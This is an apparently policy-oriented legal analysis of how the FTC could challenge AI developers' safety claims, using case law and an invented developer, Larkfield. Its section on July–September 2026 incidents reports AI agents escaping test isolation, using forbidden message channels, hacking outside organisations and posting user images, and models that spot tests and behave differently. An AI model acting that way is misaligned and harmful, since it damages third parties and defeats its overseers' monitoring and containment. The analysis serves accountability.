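- The consequences if the claim is false: these could be terrible, though they would fall mostly on people who aren't customers.
- The benefits if the claim is true: buyers gain from knowing which safeguards work, so the FTC shouldn't ask for so much evidence that careful developers stop telling them.
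- The cost of getting evidence: a few hundred test questions in English are cheap. Paying specialists to attack the model for weeks is not, but it costs little compared with training a frontier model.
- The amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable: for AI this is the least settled of the six.

For health and safety claims, the FTC often asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which roughly means tests that qualified people conducted using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Evaluators of AI models don't yet agree on such methods for many dangerous capabilities. The FTC could argue that without accepted methods, a developer should make a weaker claim. The developer could answer that it did what the best evaluators in the field do, and that the law requires a reasonable basis, not certainty.

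A company can't make up for missing evidence by testing after it makes a claim. Under the 1984 statement, the FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, how good the earlier evidence was, and how broad an order should be. A developer that tests late and gets a good result might therefore avoid a complaint or get a narrower order, but it would still have broken the law. Under the same statement, a favorable finding from an industry self-regulation group does not automatically protect a company, and the FTC would presumably treat praise from an AI evaluator the same way.

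### What *POM Wonderful* allows the FTC to demand

POM Wonderful advertised that its pomegranate juice and supplements could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company, its affiliates and its owners had spent more than $35 million on research, but the FTC found the advertising deceptive. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld that finding and most of the resulting order in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), in an opinion by Judge Srinivasan.

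POM often cited a study in which ten patients with narrowed arteries drank its juice for a year and nine did not. A measure of plaque in the arteries fell by up to 30% among the drinkers. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 patients, then found no statistically significant difference between the juice and a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning the larger trials. It would be similar for a developer to promote an early safety test after a larger one had produced worse results.

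The amount of evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. When a company says its product works (an efficacy claim), the Pfizer factors determine how much evidence it needs. When it says science has shown that the product works (an establishment claim), the standard is usually higher. If it cites a particular kind of proof, it must have exactly that proof. If it refers to science only in general terms, it needs enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

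"Our filters block weapons questions" is an efficacy claim. "Outside biologists tested our filters for a month" is an establishment claim that specifies its evidence, so the developer must be able to show that this testing took place. "Rigorous evaluations show that our model is safe" is an establishment claim that refers to scientific evidence only in general terms, and the FTC could ask specialists what evidence would convince them. Mentioning a study doesn't always create an establishment claim. The court distinguished POM's advertisements from ones that describe research in enough detail for a reader to judge it. A long system card may provide that detail, but a launch post that summarizes the card in one positive sentence probably doesn't.

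For POM's disease claims, the FTC found that experts would want at least one randomized controlled trial, a study that assigns people by chance to receive the product or not. Some of POM's experts disagreed, but the court would not reweigh their testimony because it was reviewing only whether substantial evidence supported the FTC's finding. When POM objected to the cost of trials, Srinivasan answered that a company can instead make a weaker claim and disclose the limits of its research. Words like "promising" and "preliminary" did not adequately disclose those limits because they still put a positive spin on the studies. The FTC had suggested that calling the evidence "inconclusive" might have been enough.

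The court let the FTC require one randomized trial before POM made any future disease claim, but struck down a blanket requirement of two because it could keep truthful and useful information from consumers. If the FTC wanted to require a developer to have, for example, two independent evaluations before advertising a safeguard, it would have to explain why one good evaluation wasn't enough.

Randomized trials are possible for some AI questions. A developer can give half of a group of volunteers access to a model and compare how well each half plans a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. For other questions, such as whether a model would resist being shut down, there is no obvious equivalent, and the FTC would have to rely on experts who disagree. *POM Wonderful* suggests that the courts would defer substantially to the agency's choice between them.

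In the same ruling, the court rejected an argument by POM's former president, Matthew Tupper, that the FTC had not shown he knew the advertisements were misleading. The court said knowledge matters only when the FTC seeks money, and here the FTC wanted only an order governing future conduct. The order could also name Tupper because he had taken part in the advertising and had authority over it. An AI executive who approves a false safety claim in good faith could be named in a similar order.

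### What outsiders have been able to check

Outside researchers have tried to check whether developers keep their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies: the seven that made the July 2023 commitments, eight more that joined that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the eight commitments. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers did not use press reports or leaks.

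The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could score zero in this study without having broken a commitment, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. A score of 1 rests on the company's own account, so it doesn't prove compliance either. In court, the study would mostly help the FTC decide which records to request.

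The commitment to publish reports on new models is different because the company promised publication itself. The FTC doesn't need internal records to know that no report exists, but it would still have to show that the commitment covered the model. That is a little easier to show for companies that joined in September 2023 because the later text, as Wang and colleagues note, covers models more powerful than the company's own current best, with no reference to the rest of the industry.

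Developers have released several models without publishing a report on time or at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments over that release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

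The dates in these cases are public, and nobody seriously disputes them. But publishing a model card late doesn't prove the testing was late, because a company can finish its tests before a launch and write them up afterwards. A developer might also argue that it never promised a card on launch day, or that the release was experimental or too minor to count. The FTC would first have to identify the promise and then interpret words like "frontier" and "significant".

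It is easy to check whether a company published a safety framework by February 2025, as promised in Seoul, but much harder to judge whether the framework was good enough. xAI had published a draft, and a court would have to decide whether a draft fulfills the promise.

The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is broader but would be weaker evidence. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades based on dozens of indicators across six areas. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade among eight companies was a C+. The grades measure how well the panel thinks companies manage risk, and a company can get a D for risks it never promised to manage. A grade therefore doesn't prove any statement false, though an expert on the panel might be a useful witness about what a reasonable developer would do.

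### The incidents of July to September 2026

The most detailed evidence about what happens inside these companies has come from the companies themselves, after their models broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier made the promises already described, in the 2023 White House commitments and in their own frameworks. Those promises mostly concerned models the companies were about to release, and the companies did not tell customers in any of them that a model under test could never reach the internet.

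The main events of 2026 were as follows:

- April: during a security test, a Claude model got into a real organization's systems. According to Willison (2026), this was the earliest of three such incidents that Anthropic later found.
- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, exchanging messages through a channel it was not supposed to use. The team also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this as the first internal observation.
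- 27 June: a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- 5 July: OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, made repairs and then resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- 8 to 13 July: OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) places the peak between 11 and 13 July.
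- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the breach. It had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.
- 19 to 21 July: another alert led OpenAI to its own models. The company connected them to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed its three incidents. It had begun checking its records only the week before, after OpenAI's announcement.
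- 26 August: OpenAI published a technical report that included the warning signs from May and June.
- 5 September: OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had described it the day before and had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).
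- 25 September: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, adds that the company had notified dozens of third parties whose sites or services the agents may have affected.

OpenAI separately reported that its models had reached the public internet during tests at two outside evaluators. Three days after the disclosure about images, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that agents had also read Census data and reposted Securities and Exchange Commission data. Constantin added that OpenAI had paused training for a review expected to take months.

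Both companies replied that these were tests and that they had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have added a layer of defense that its tests lacked. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* also quotes the company defending testing a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of".

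If a developer tells customers that ChatGPT or Claude blocks certain hacking requests, a failure with the block switched off doesn't make the claim false. But that defense doesn't work for a claim about the test environment itself. In its July disclosure, OpenAI described that environment as "highly isolated" but also said that the models had got out, so it would be hard to argue that the post misled readers. A June sales presentation with the same phrase and no mention of the problem would be much more useful to the FTC. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, similarly distinguishes an instruction to a model, which isn't advertising, from a sales deck that tells business customers their agents run in contained environments.

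OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability. OpenAI later described Astra as its first Critical model, which implies that it did not think the research model mainly responsible for the attack had reached that level. FTC staff would want to know who made that judgment and when.

They would also want to know who had seen the warnings. OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the improvised message channel or understand its significance. That might explain an honest mistake, but the law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. From late May, OpenAI had evidence against any claim that its test environment kept models off the internet, even if the people writing its public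 statements did not know about that evidence.

OpenAI stated in its August account that the Hugging Face events "did not affect OpenAI customer data". A month later, it disclosed the posted images. Both statements can be true because the images came from other incidents. The FTC would ask when OpenAI first learned about the images, and whether a reasonable customer would have read the August post as reassurance about user data in general. The FTC could call the silence a misleading omission if staff already knew about the images in August, but it would have little to charge on this point if they found them in September.

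The images are also the part of the story closest to the FTC's usual work. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data, but few would have expected that their pictures might end up on a public website. The links were unlisted, and OpenAI had removed most of the images by the time it disclosed the incident. FTC staff would compare the incident with what the privacy policy told users about where their data goes.

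The wiki episode is harder to use. A company that doesn't disclose an embarrassing event hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, unless it had led people to expect disclosure. OpenAI responded by promising a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior, meaning model behavior that goes against the developer's intentions. If OpenAI publishes one, failing to disclose a later episode could contradict an express promise.

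In Anthropic's case, the mistake was simpler. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), the company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, suspended cyber tests that might reach the public internet, and took "full responsibility". It said it had found no evidence of lasting harm or of stolen or exposed sensitive information. (By late September it had reported a fourth case.)

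CyberScoop reported that two of the three organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. According to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, Anthropic had not yet contacted one of the three when it published its account. The company can fairly say that it looked for the problem, found it and announced it within about a week. However, if a customer document had described these tests as cut off from the internet, that description would have been false from the first run, whether or not the partner was to blame.

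The FTC opened its investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and it has demanded incident records from AI companies before. Most of the information public so far comes from the developers' own reviews. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that around 700 agents took part. But Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, were at least as worried by the limits of that investigation as by its findings.

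### A reasonable basis for "tested", "monitored", "contained" and "safe"

These four words appear often in what developers publish, and each would need different evidence.

"Tested" is the easiest claim to support if the developer means only that tests took place. The developer needs records showing that, before it made the claim, someone had tested the version customers received or one close enough to it. Most readers will also take the word to mean that the tests were serious and that the model did acceptably well. A developer that ran good tests, got alarming results and then advertised the model as "tested" would be misleading people with a literally true statement.

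"Monitored" could mean that a tool watches the system, or that the company catches and stops bad behavior. In June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert and people decided to let the test continue. A claim only that OpenAI monitored the test would have been true, but a claim that its monitoring stops dangerous activity would have been hard to defend. To support the stronger claim, a developer would need to know roughly how much its monitors miss, which it could estimate by planting examples of bad behavior and counting how many the monitors find. It would also need some record of how quickly staff respond to an alert.

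A developer needs more than a design document to support a claim that its models are "contained." Anthropic's tests went wrong because people had a false belief about a connection that a simple check could have corrected. OpenAI's models got past real barriers. A reasonable basis for the claim would probably include an inspection of the actual setup and an attempt by skilled people, or other models, to get out of it. The evidence also has to be current because new customers read a website's claims every day. A developer that learns of an escape can't keep relying on an inspection done before it.

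An unqualified "safe" has the same problem as Firestone's "Safe Tire". A developer can substantiate a narrower claim, such as that the model refused 98% of a described set of dangerous requests but that skilled attackers could still get around the refusals in some cases. Companies presumably prefer "safe" because the narrower claim may look worse in marketing.

All four claims face a further difficulty when a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently than it would with customers. Anthropic ran into this when it rebuilt one of its July incidents as a simulation and put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through it. Both took harmful actions less often than the earlier model, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning. In every case of harmful action, the model had first stated that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious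 about applying the results to the real world.

That caution seems right, since models' judgments about their surroundings are unreliable. CyberScoop reports that in the original incidents, Opus 4.7 recognized that the systems were real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. The newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

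An evaluation can still be informative, and a claim based on it can still be honest, even if the model recognized that it was being tested. The FTC would ask what the developer knew and what it told readers. A system card that reports a good score and adds that the model often suspected a test gives readers a fair idea of how reliable the score is. If the developer's own researchers had warned that such suspicion made the score unreliable, and the company published the score without saying so, the omission would closely resemble POM's failure to disclose its larger trials.

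### Larkfield's four releases

Larkfield, the invented developer, publishes the sentence "we complete dangerous-capability tests before every frontier release and publish the results". Over one year it releases four models, in February, May, August and November, and finishes testing all but the August model before launch. That model goes on sale on 4 August, but its tests end on 21 August because a contractor was late. Larkfield publishes the results in September without saying when the tests took place.

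The launch announcement and the log of the test runs are enough to prove the statement false. Larkfield waited for the tests before three of its four launches, but it had said "every". The statement became false on 4 August, so a business customer who signed a contract on 10 August read a false description of the product. The description was still true for a customer who signed in March, unless Larkfield was already planning to launch models without waiting for their tests.

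Larkfield could argue that the release was a minor update, but this would be less convincing if the launch post had called the August model "our most capable model yet". A better argument would be that engineers had tested an earlier version in July. Its strength would depend on how much the model changed afterwards and whether the July tests covered the same dangers. Larkfield could not defend itself by showing that the contractor caused the delay or that nobody in marketing knew about it.

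Larkfield promised to test before release, and the tests on 21 August came afterwards, so the promise was false even if they found nothing dangerous. In that case, customers were arguably never at risk, and the commissioners might decide to spend their time on something else.

Suppose Larkfield had also written on its 4 August launch page, "our tests show that this model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". On that day Larkfield had completed no tests of the model it was selling. Larkfield cited tests as its proof, so under *POM Wonderful* it needed that proof before publishing the claim. The FTC could charge lack of substantiation without determining whether the model was dangerous.

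## Proving the statement mattered to customers

A false or unsupported safety statement is deceptive only if it is material, meaning likely to affect customers' decisions or behavior regarding the product. Materiality is easy to show in most FTC cases because the agency can presume it. It could be the hardest part to prove in an AI safety case, because many safety commitments are meant to protect people who will never use the product.

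### What the FTC can presume

Under its 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that a claim is material if it is express, if the company intended to imply it, or if the company knew or should have known it was false. The FTC also treats a claim as material if it significantly involves health or safety, or if it concerns a product's central characteristics, such as its cost or whether it works. Several of these grounds can apply at once. In *Novartis v. FTC* (2000), a case about advertisements for Doan's back-pain pills, the FTC had presumed materiality because the claim was intentional and concerned both health and the product's efficacy, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

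The presumption that express claims matter to customers rests on the idea that a business wouldn't promote something its customers don't care about. But the 1983 statement takes this idea from a Supreme Court opinion that limits it to cases without "factors that would distort the decision to advertise". Several such factors apply to safety frameworks, including California's publication requirement, the Seoul pledge and the wish to impress regulators or future employees. A developer could therefore argue that its framework is weak evidence of what its customers want. That argument is much weaker for a sentence the company chose to put on a sales page.

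Materiality also explains why the FTC doesn't have to prove actual injury in a deception case. In the 1983 statement, the FTC reasoned that if customers would probably have chosen differently without the deception, injury is likely, so injury and materiality are "different names for the same concept". It repeated the point in *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), a decision about tractors that could spray hot gasoline at their drivers. The FTC could therefore bring a deception case over a skipped test for bioweapons risk even if nobody had used the model to make a weapon.

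### How a company can rebut the presumption

A company can offer evidence that its claim didn't matter to customers, and the FTC has to consider it. In a 2015 case against Nomi Technologies, the commissioners disagreed about how strong that evidence must be. Nomi tracked shoppers in stores by detecting signals from their phones. Its privacy policy promised that people could opt out on its website and in any store that used the service. The website opt-out worked, but the stores offered no way to opt out.

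Wright (2015) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright* that the missing option made no difference to shoppers. Of the 3,840 visitors to Nomi's website in the relevant period, 146 (3.8%) opted out there. He considered this rate high compared with opt-out rates for other kinds of online tracking, and inferred that people who cared had used the first option they saw. He also warned that such cases would discourage companies from making voluntary promises, since no law had required Nomi to post a privacy policy.

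For the majority, Ramirez, Brill and McSweeny (2015) answered in *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* that the figures could not show what the other 96.2% of visitors had meant to do, since some might have been waiting to opt out in a store. They also quoted an earlier FTC ruling that materiality depends on a claim's likely effect on a consumer "who has been reached and deceived", regardless of how many people the claim reached. A developer therefore couldn't win just by showing that hardly anyone reads its safety framework.

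Nomi settled, so no court reviewed the majority's reasoning. The International Center for Law & Economics objected that the FTC had nearly abandoned the materiality requirement by presuming that privacy policies meet it. Wright was a Republican, and his view may also have more support at the agency now. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) notes that President Trump removed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

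An AI developer would have better data than Nomi did. It could count how many people read its framework before subscribing, or compare cancellations before and after customers learned of a broken promise. If it notified thousands of business customers that a test had been late and none asked about it, that would be fairly good evidence that the promise didn't matter to them. A flat cancellation rate after a news story would be weaker evidence, because many customers wouldn't have seen the story and others might find switching a nuisance.

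### Whose decision a safety framework affects

Section 5 doesn't define "consumer", and its ban on deceptive practices doesn't contain the word. The ban protects people whether or not they pay the company. In Nomi's case, the FTC was protecting shoppers, although the stores paid for the service. Someone with a free ChatGPT account is therefore covered, just like a subscriber.

It is harder to say whether a safety framework affects which chatbot that person uses. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Yet 59% of the 592 people who ranked both ChatGPT and Claude for trustworthiness put Claude higher, so trust clearly isn't the only thing that decides which assistant people use.

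Trust may still decide some customers' choices. Of the people who used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it. The FTC might prefer the opposite explanation, that people who already trusted Claude were more likely to choose it, and the survey can't rule that out.

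The survey also included an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company used them for training, and whether answers contained sponsored content. People put the highest value, $11.20 a month, on keeping human reviewers out of their conversations. That suggests customers will pay for promises about company conduct they can't observe. But none of the plans mentioned safety tests, so the survey is weak evidence that anyone chooses an assistant because of a safety framework. The FTC could commission a similar experiment comparing a plan from a developer that finishes its dangerous-capability tests before release with one from a developer that doesn't.

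Business buyers are more likely to read safety documents, and may ask for them. In December 2025, for example, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask vendors of large language models for certain documents, including a model or system card. The office was mainly concerned with whether the models were truthful and politically neutral, and its instruction doesn't show how often banks or hospitals ask about catastrophic risk. But when a buyer does ask, the question is evidence that the answer matters. The FTC could search the developer's sales files for security questionnaires, contract drafts, and emails in which sales staff sent the framework to a hesitant customer.

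The main authority for treating businesses as consumers comes from a dispute over telephone equipment. NorVergence leased small businesses, churches and other nonprofits a "Matrix" box that was supposed to cut their phone bills. The box was ordinary equipment worth at most about $1,300, but the leases could cost more than $100,000 over five years. NorVergence collapsed, and a finance company that had bought about 800 of the leases kept demanding payment. The FTC sued the finance company, which argued that Section 5 protected only people buying for personal or household use.

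In *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp* (2008), Magistrate Judge Cole rejected that argument. He reasoned that Congress had written a household-use limit into other consumer laws but not into the FTC Act, and that the FTC had long counted businesses among the people it protects. A law firm wrote on JD Supra that it knew of no other decision in which a company had directly challenged the FTC's broad reading. A later court, quoted by the law firm Severson, followed Cole's ruling when a debt collector argued that the FTC Act didn't cover its dealings with commercial debtors.

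The ruling has some weaknesses as a precedent. It comes from a trial court at an early stage of a case, and Cole relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, which told courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Cole's points about the text and history of the Act don't depend on that doctrine, though, and they would apply to a large hospital chain as well as to a small church. (A developer might prefer another line in the opinion, which lists a consumer's "reasonable and detrimental reliance" as an element of deception. That is hard to square with the 1983 statement, which asks only what is likely.)

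A software company whose product sends requests to a model through an API is a slightly harder case, because it buys access to the model to make something else. One dictionary Cole quoted defines a consumer as someone who acquires goods for direct use rather than for resale or use in production. Another definition he quoted is simply "a customer, purchaser". FTC staff treated API customers as protected in their January 2024 post, and Cole's reasoning supports them. These customers may also have the strongest commercial reasons to care about safety, because a model that attacks other systems or goes offline for an investigation could ruin their products.

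A developer's safety record may matter to investors, but buying its shares is a different decision from choosing its chatbot. False statements to a developer's shareholders are mainly a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The FTC can act when the investment is the product being sold. For example, it has upheld charges against a company that sold remote land as an investment without disclosing that the land was poorly suited to that purpose.

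A lawmaker might vote against an AI bill because developers have promised to test their models voluntarily. If the promise is false, it has affected an important decision, but not one about buying or using a product. The FTC would still need to show that the promise was likely to influence customers. The company's statements to lawmakers could help show this. If an executive had testified that customers demand strong safety practices, the company could hardly argue in a later case that customers don't care about them.

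### When the promise protects the public

The developer's best argument is that breaking a promise to stop a model from helping terrorists doesn't harm customers in particular, because the promise protects everybody. A subscriber's chatbot writes the same emails whether or not the company finished its bioweapons tests. Canceling won't make the subscriber safer from an epidemic, and a neighbor who has never used AI faces the same danger. Firestone's "Safe Tire" claim was about the driver's safety, and the FTC's presumption about safety claims makes most sense when the danger is to the buyer. On this view, the FTC would be using a law about purchases to regulate a danger to the whole country, which Congress hasn't authorized it to do.

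The FTC's best answer is that a claim can be material because customers care about other people. Under the 1983 statement, the agency doesn't ask whether consumers' preferences are justified. The statement also cites a legal treatise in support of the point that a fact can be material without affecting anyone's finances, because ordinary people care about "more-or-less sentimental considerations". For example, someone who pays extra for eggs from uncaged hens has been cheated if the hens were in cages, even though the eggs are much the same.

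In the 1970s the FTC also challenged a claim about a public benefit, when Standard Oil of California advertised that its F-310 gasoline additive would significantly reduce pollution from every car that used it. Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits people outside the car, and one driver's choice of gasoline makes almost no difference to a city's air. The FTC still treated this as a deception case, and a federal appeals court upheld its order with changes. The comparison with AI safety tests isn't perfect, because the additive was part of the product and drivers could at least feel that their own cars were polluting less, whereas developers run safety tests before the product reaches anyone.

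Both sides could use a passage in *International Harvester* about companies that say nothing. The commissioners pointed out that some shoppers might want to know a canning company's policy on trade with Chile, but that companies can't be expected to disclose every fact of this kind. A developer could argue that bioweapons tests are likewise something a few customers care about but most never consider. But if the canner had printed "we do not trade with Chile" on its labels and then traded with Chile, it would have made a false express claim, and the FTC could presume that the claim was material.

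The FTC has the better legal argument when a developer has made an express promise in its sales material. It is more likely to struggle with the facts, because a developer might produce good evidence that almost no customers would have acted differently. Proving that the promise mattered is easier when the customers are businesses, since they can have practical reasons to care about risks to the public. A hospital, for example, may not want to explain to its patients why it bought a model from a company that skipped its safety tests. The proof is easier still for promises about hacking, because the next organization a model breaks into could be a customer.

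### When unfairness is the better charge

Deception law works poorly for an injured person who never saw the claim and never chose the product. Suppose a model escapes from a test and destroys the appointment records of a dental clinic that has never dealt with the developer. A false promise to contain the model may have deceived the developer's customers, but it didn't influence anything the clinic did. The FTC could charge deception on the customers' behalf, but it would need an unfairness charge to address the clinic's injury directly.

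*International Harvester* explains how the FTC distinguishes the two. The company had built about 1.3 million gasoline tractors with the fuel tank close to the engine. Engine heat could build up pressure in the tank, and if the driver loosened the cap, gasoline could shoot out and catch fire. The company had known about such incidents since 1955. It gave incomplete warnings for years before mailing a clear one to about 630,000 customers in 1980, with an offer of a free, safer cap. By then at least one person had died and eleven others had been burned.

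The commissioners decided this was not deception. Silence can deceive if it turns a true statement into a half-truth, or if buyers reasonably take it to mean the product is fit for ordinary use. But twelve accidents among 1.3 million tractors over more than forty years did not make the tractors unfit. The company had said nothing about a rare danger, which the commissioners called a "pure omission". They thought treating all such silence as deception would force companies to disclose an almost endless list of facts.

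The commissioners did find the failure to warn unfair. The injuries were few but severe. The company's warning program had cost about $2.8 million, which the commissioners considered small compared with the injuries it could have prevented. Farmers couldn't reasonably avoid the danger, because they had heard that removing a hot fuel cap was bad practice but not that it could cover them in burning gasoline. The FTC issued no order, since the company had by then warned its customers and stopped making gasoline tractors.

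If an AI developer falsely tells customers that it tests every model for hacking, the FTC can charge it with deception without weighing the costs and benefits of its conduct. The FTC could also charge unfairness, which requires that weighing, if the same conduct injured people who never saw the claim.

The people injured by an unfair practice don't have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld an unfairness ruling against a website that sold confidential telephone records. The website had injured the people whose records it sold, and they had never agreed to deal with it.

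Unfairness is harder to use against a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In *International Harvester*, the commissioners had forty years of accident figures, and they wrote that without such experience they would rely on the best indirect evidence available. For an AI model, that might be the developer's own capability tests or a series of smaller incidents. The developer would point to the model's benefits to millions of users. The FTC could reply that it was challenging the release of the model without a test, and that a few weeks' delay would have preserved nearly all of those benefits. It would still have to show that skipping the test was likely to cause substantial injury, and the developer may be the only one with the evidence. Commissioners might also be reluctant to try, since Republican commissioners tend to use unfairness more sparingly, according to Privacy Security Academy.

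### Larkfield's subscriber and its hospital

Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, began selling its August model on 4 August, 17 days before it finished the tests it had promised in its safety framework and on its page for business customers.

One of Larkfield's customers is a student who subscribed on 6 August because a friend recommended the chatbot for chemistry homework. She never saw either document. The FTC could still start by presuming that an express claim is material, and it would ask how the claim would affect a subscriber who did read it. But suppose Larkfield can show that only a handful of subscribers opened the framework that summer, and that cancellations didn't rise when it later emailed every subscriber about the late tests. The email would be the better evidence, because it reached people who had never opened the framework. A case built only on subscribers like the student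 would then be weak unless the FTC had a survey or supporting witnesses.

The other customer is a nonprofit hospital that signed a three-year contract on 10 August to have the model summarize patients' records. Before signing, its security team sent Larkfield a questionnaire asking whether the company had tested the model for hacking ability and other dangerous capabilities. A salesperson answered by pasting in the promise from the business page. Under Cole's ruling, a nonprofit can be a consumer, and the hospital had asked about the fact that Larkfield misstated. Larkfield might find an email showing that the hospital had already picked the model on price, but it would then have to explain why the hospital asked about the testing.

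If the model later exposed the hospital's records, the patients' complaint would differ from the hospital's, because they hadn't read the questionnaire or chosen Larkfield. The FTC could use the false answer to charge Larkfield with deceiving the hospital, but for the patients' own injury it would have to prove that releasing the model before finishing the tests was unfair.

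## How the FTC has demanded information from AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Larkfield, the invented developer, holds most of the records that would decide a case against it, including its test logs, sales emails and any notes on why it launched the August model early. FTC staff would usually have to open an inquiry and demand those records to see them.

Three such inquiries into how leading chatbot developers treat consumers have become public. The FTC sent a CID to OpenAI in July 2023, and CIDs to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. In September 2025 it sent seven companies 6(b) orders, compulsory requests for information for a study that has no specific law-enforcement purpose. (The agency also used 6(b) orders in January 2024 to study cloud companies' investments in AI developers, but that study was about competition.)

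### What a CID can compel

Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the FTC may use only one compulsory tool to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, the civil investigative demand (CID). It can use a CID to obtain documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony. Documents include electronic records, so staff can ask for engineers' chat messages as well as finished reports.

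To send a CID, the FTC needs reason to believe that the recipient may have information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice, but it doesn't need to suspect the recipient of anything. This is much easier to establish than the standard for a complaint, which is reason to believe that a company has broken the law. Staff investigating Larkfield could therefore send one CID to Larkfield and another to the contractor whose tests ran late. A confidentiality clause in the contractor's agreement with Larkfield would not excuse it from answering.

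In a civil investigative demand (CID), the FTC must state what conduct it is investigating and which law that conduct may violate. For this purpose, the U.S. Code defines a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice or an antitrust violation. In practice the statement can be quite general, but the company can at least learn from it whether the FTC is investigating possible deception.

A commissioner has to sign each CID, acting under a resolution the Commission has adopted. In November 2023 the FTC approved a resolution for investigations involving AI. Compliance Week described it as streamlining the agency's ability to issue CIDs. The resolution lasts ten years, so staff probably didn't need a new one for the 2026 investigation.

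A company can withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice. This could matter after an AI incident, because companies often have lawyers run the internal review. The lawyers' memo on what went wrong may be privileged, but the underlying facts are not, so the FTC could still demand logs, alerts and testimony from on-call staff.

### How a company contests a CID

A company that thinks a demand is too broad starts by talking to FTC staff, who can agree to narrow it or allow more time. If that fails, the company can file a petition to quash, which asks the Commission to cancel or limit the demand. The petition is usually due within 20 days of receiving the CID, or by the date for answering the CID if that comes sooner, but the FTC can extend the deadline. For example, NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash* (2026) reached the agency in January 2026 and challenged a demand dated May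 2025.

Petitioning has two drawbacks. The commissioners who decide the petition belong to the agency that sent the demand, and they normally publish both the petition and their decision. An AI developer that wants to keep an investigation quiet may prefer to negotiate.

If the company loses, it can still refuse to answer. The FTC warns businesses to respond in a reasonable and timely manner "or face legal consequences", but it has to ask a federal court to enforce the CID. The company can be held in contempt only if it disobeys the court's order.

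Courts usually side with the agency at that stage. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a case about reports the FTC had ordered companies to file, courts will enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. If a developer had mentioned its bioweapons tests on a sales page, a judge would probably find the test records relevant without deciding whether the claim was material, even if the developer argued that the tests had nothing to do with consumers.

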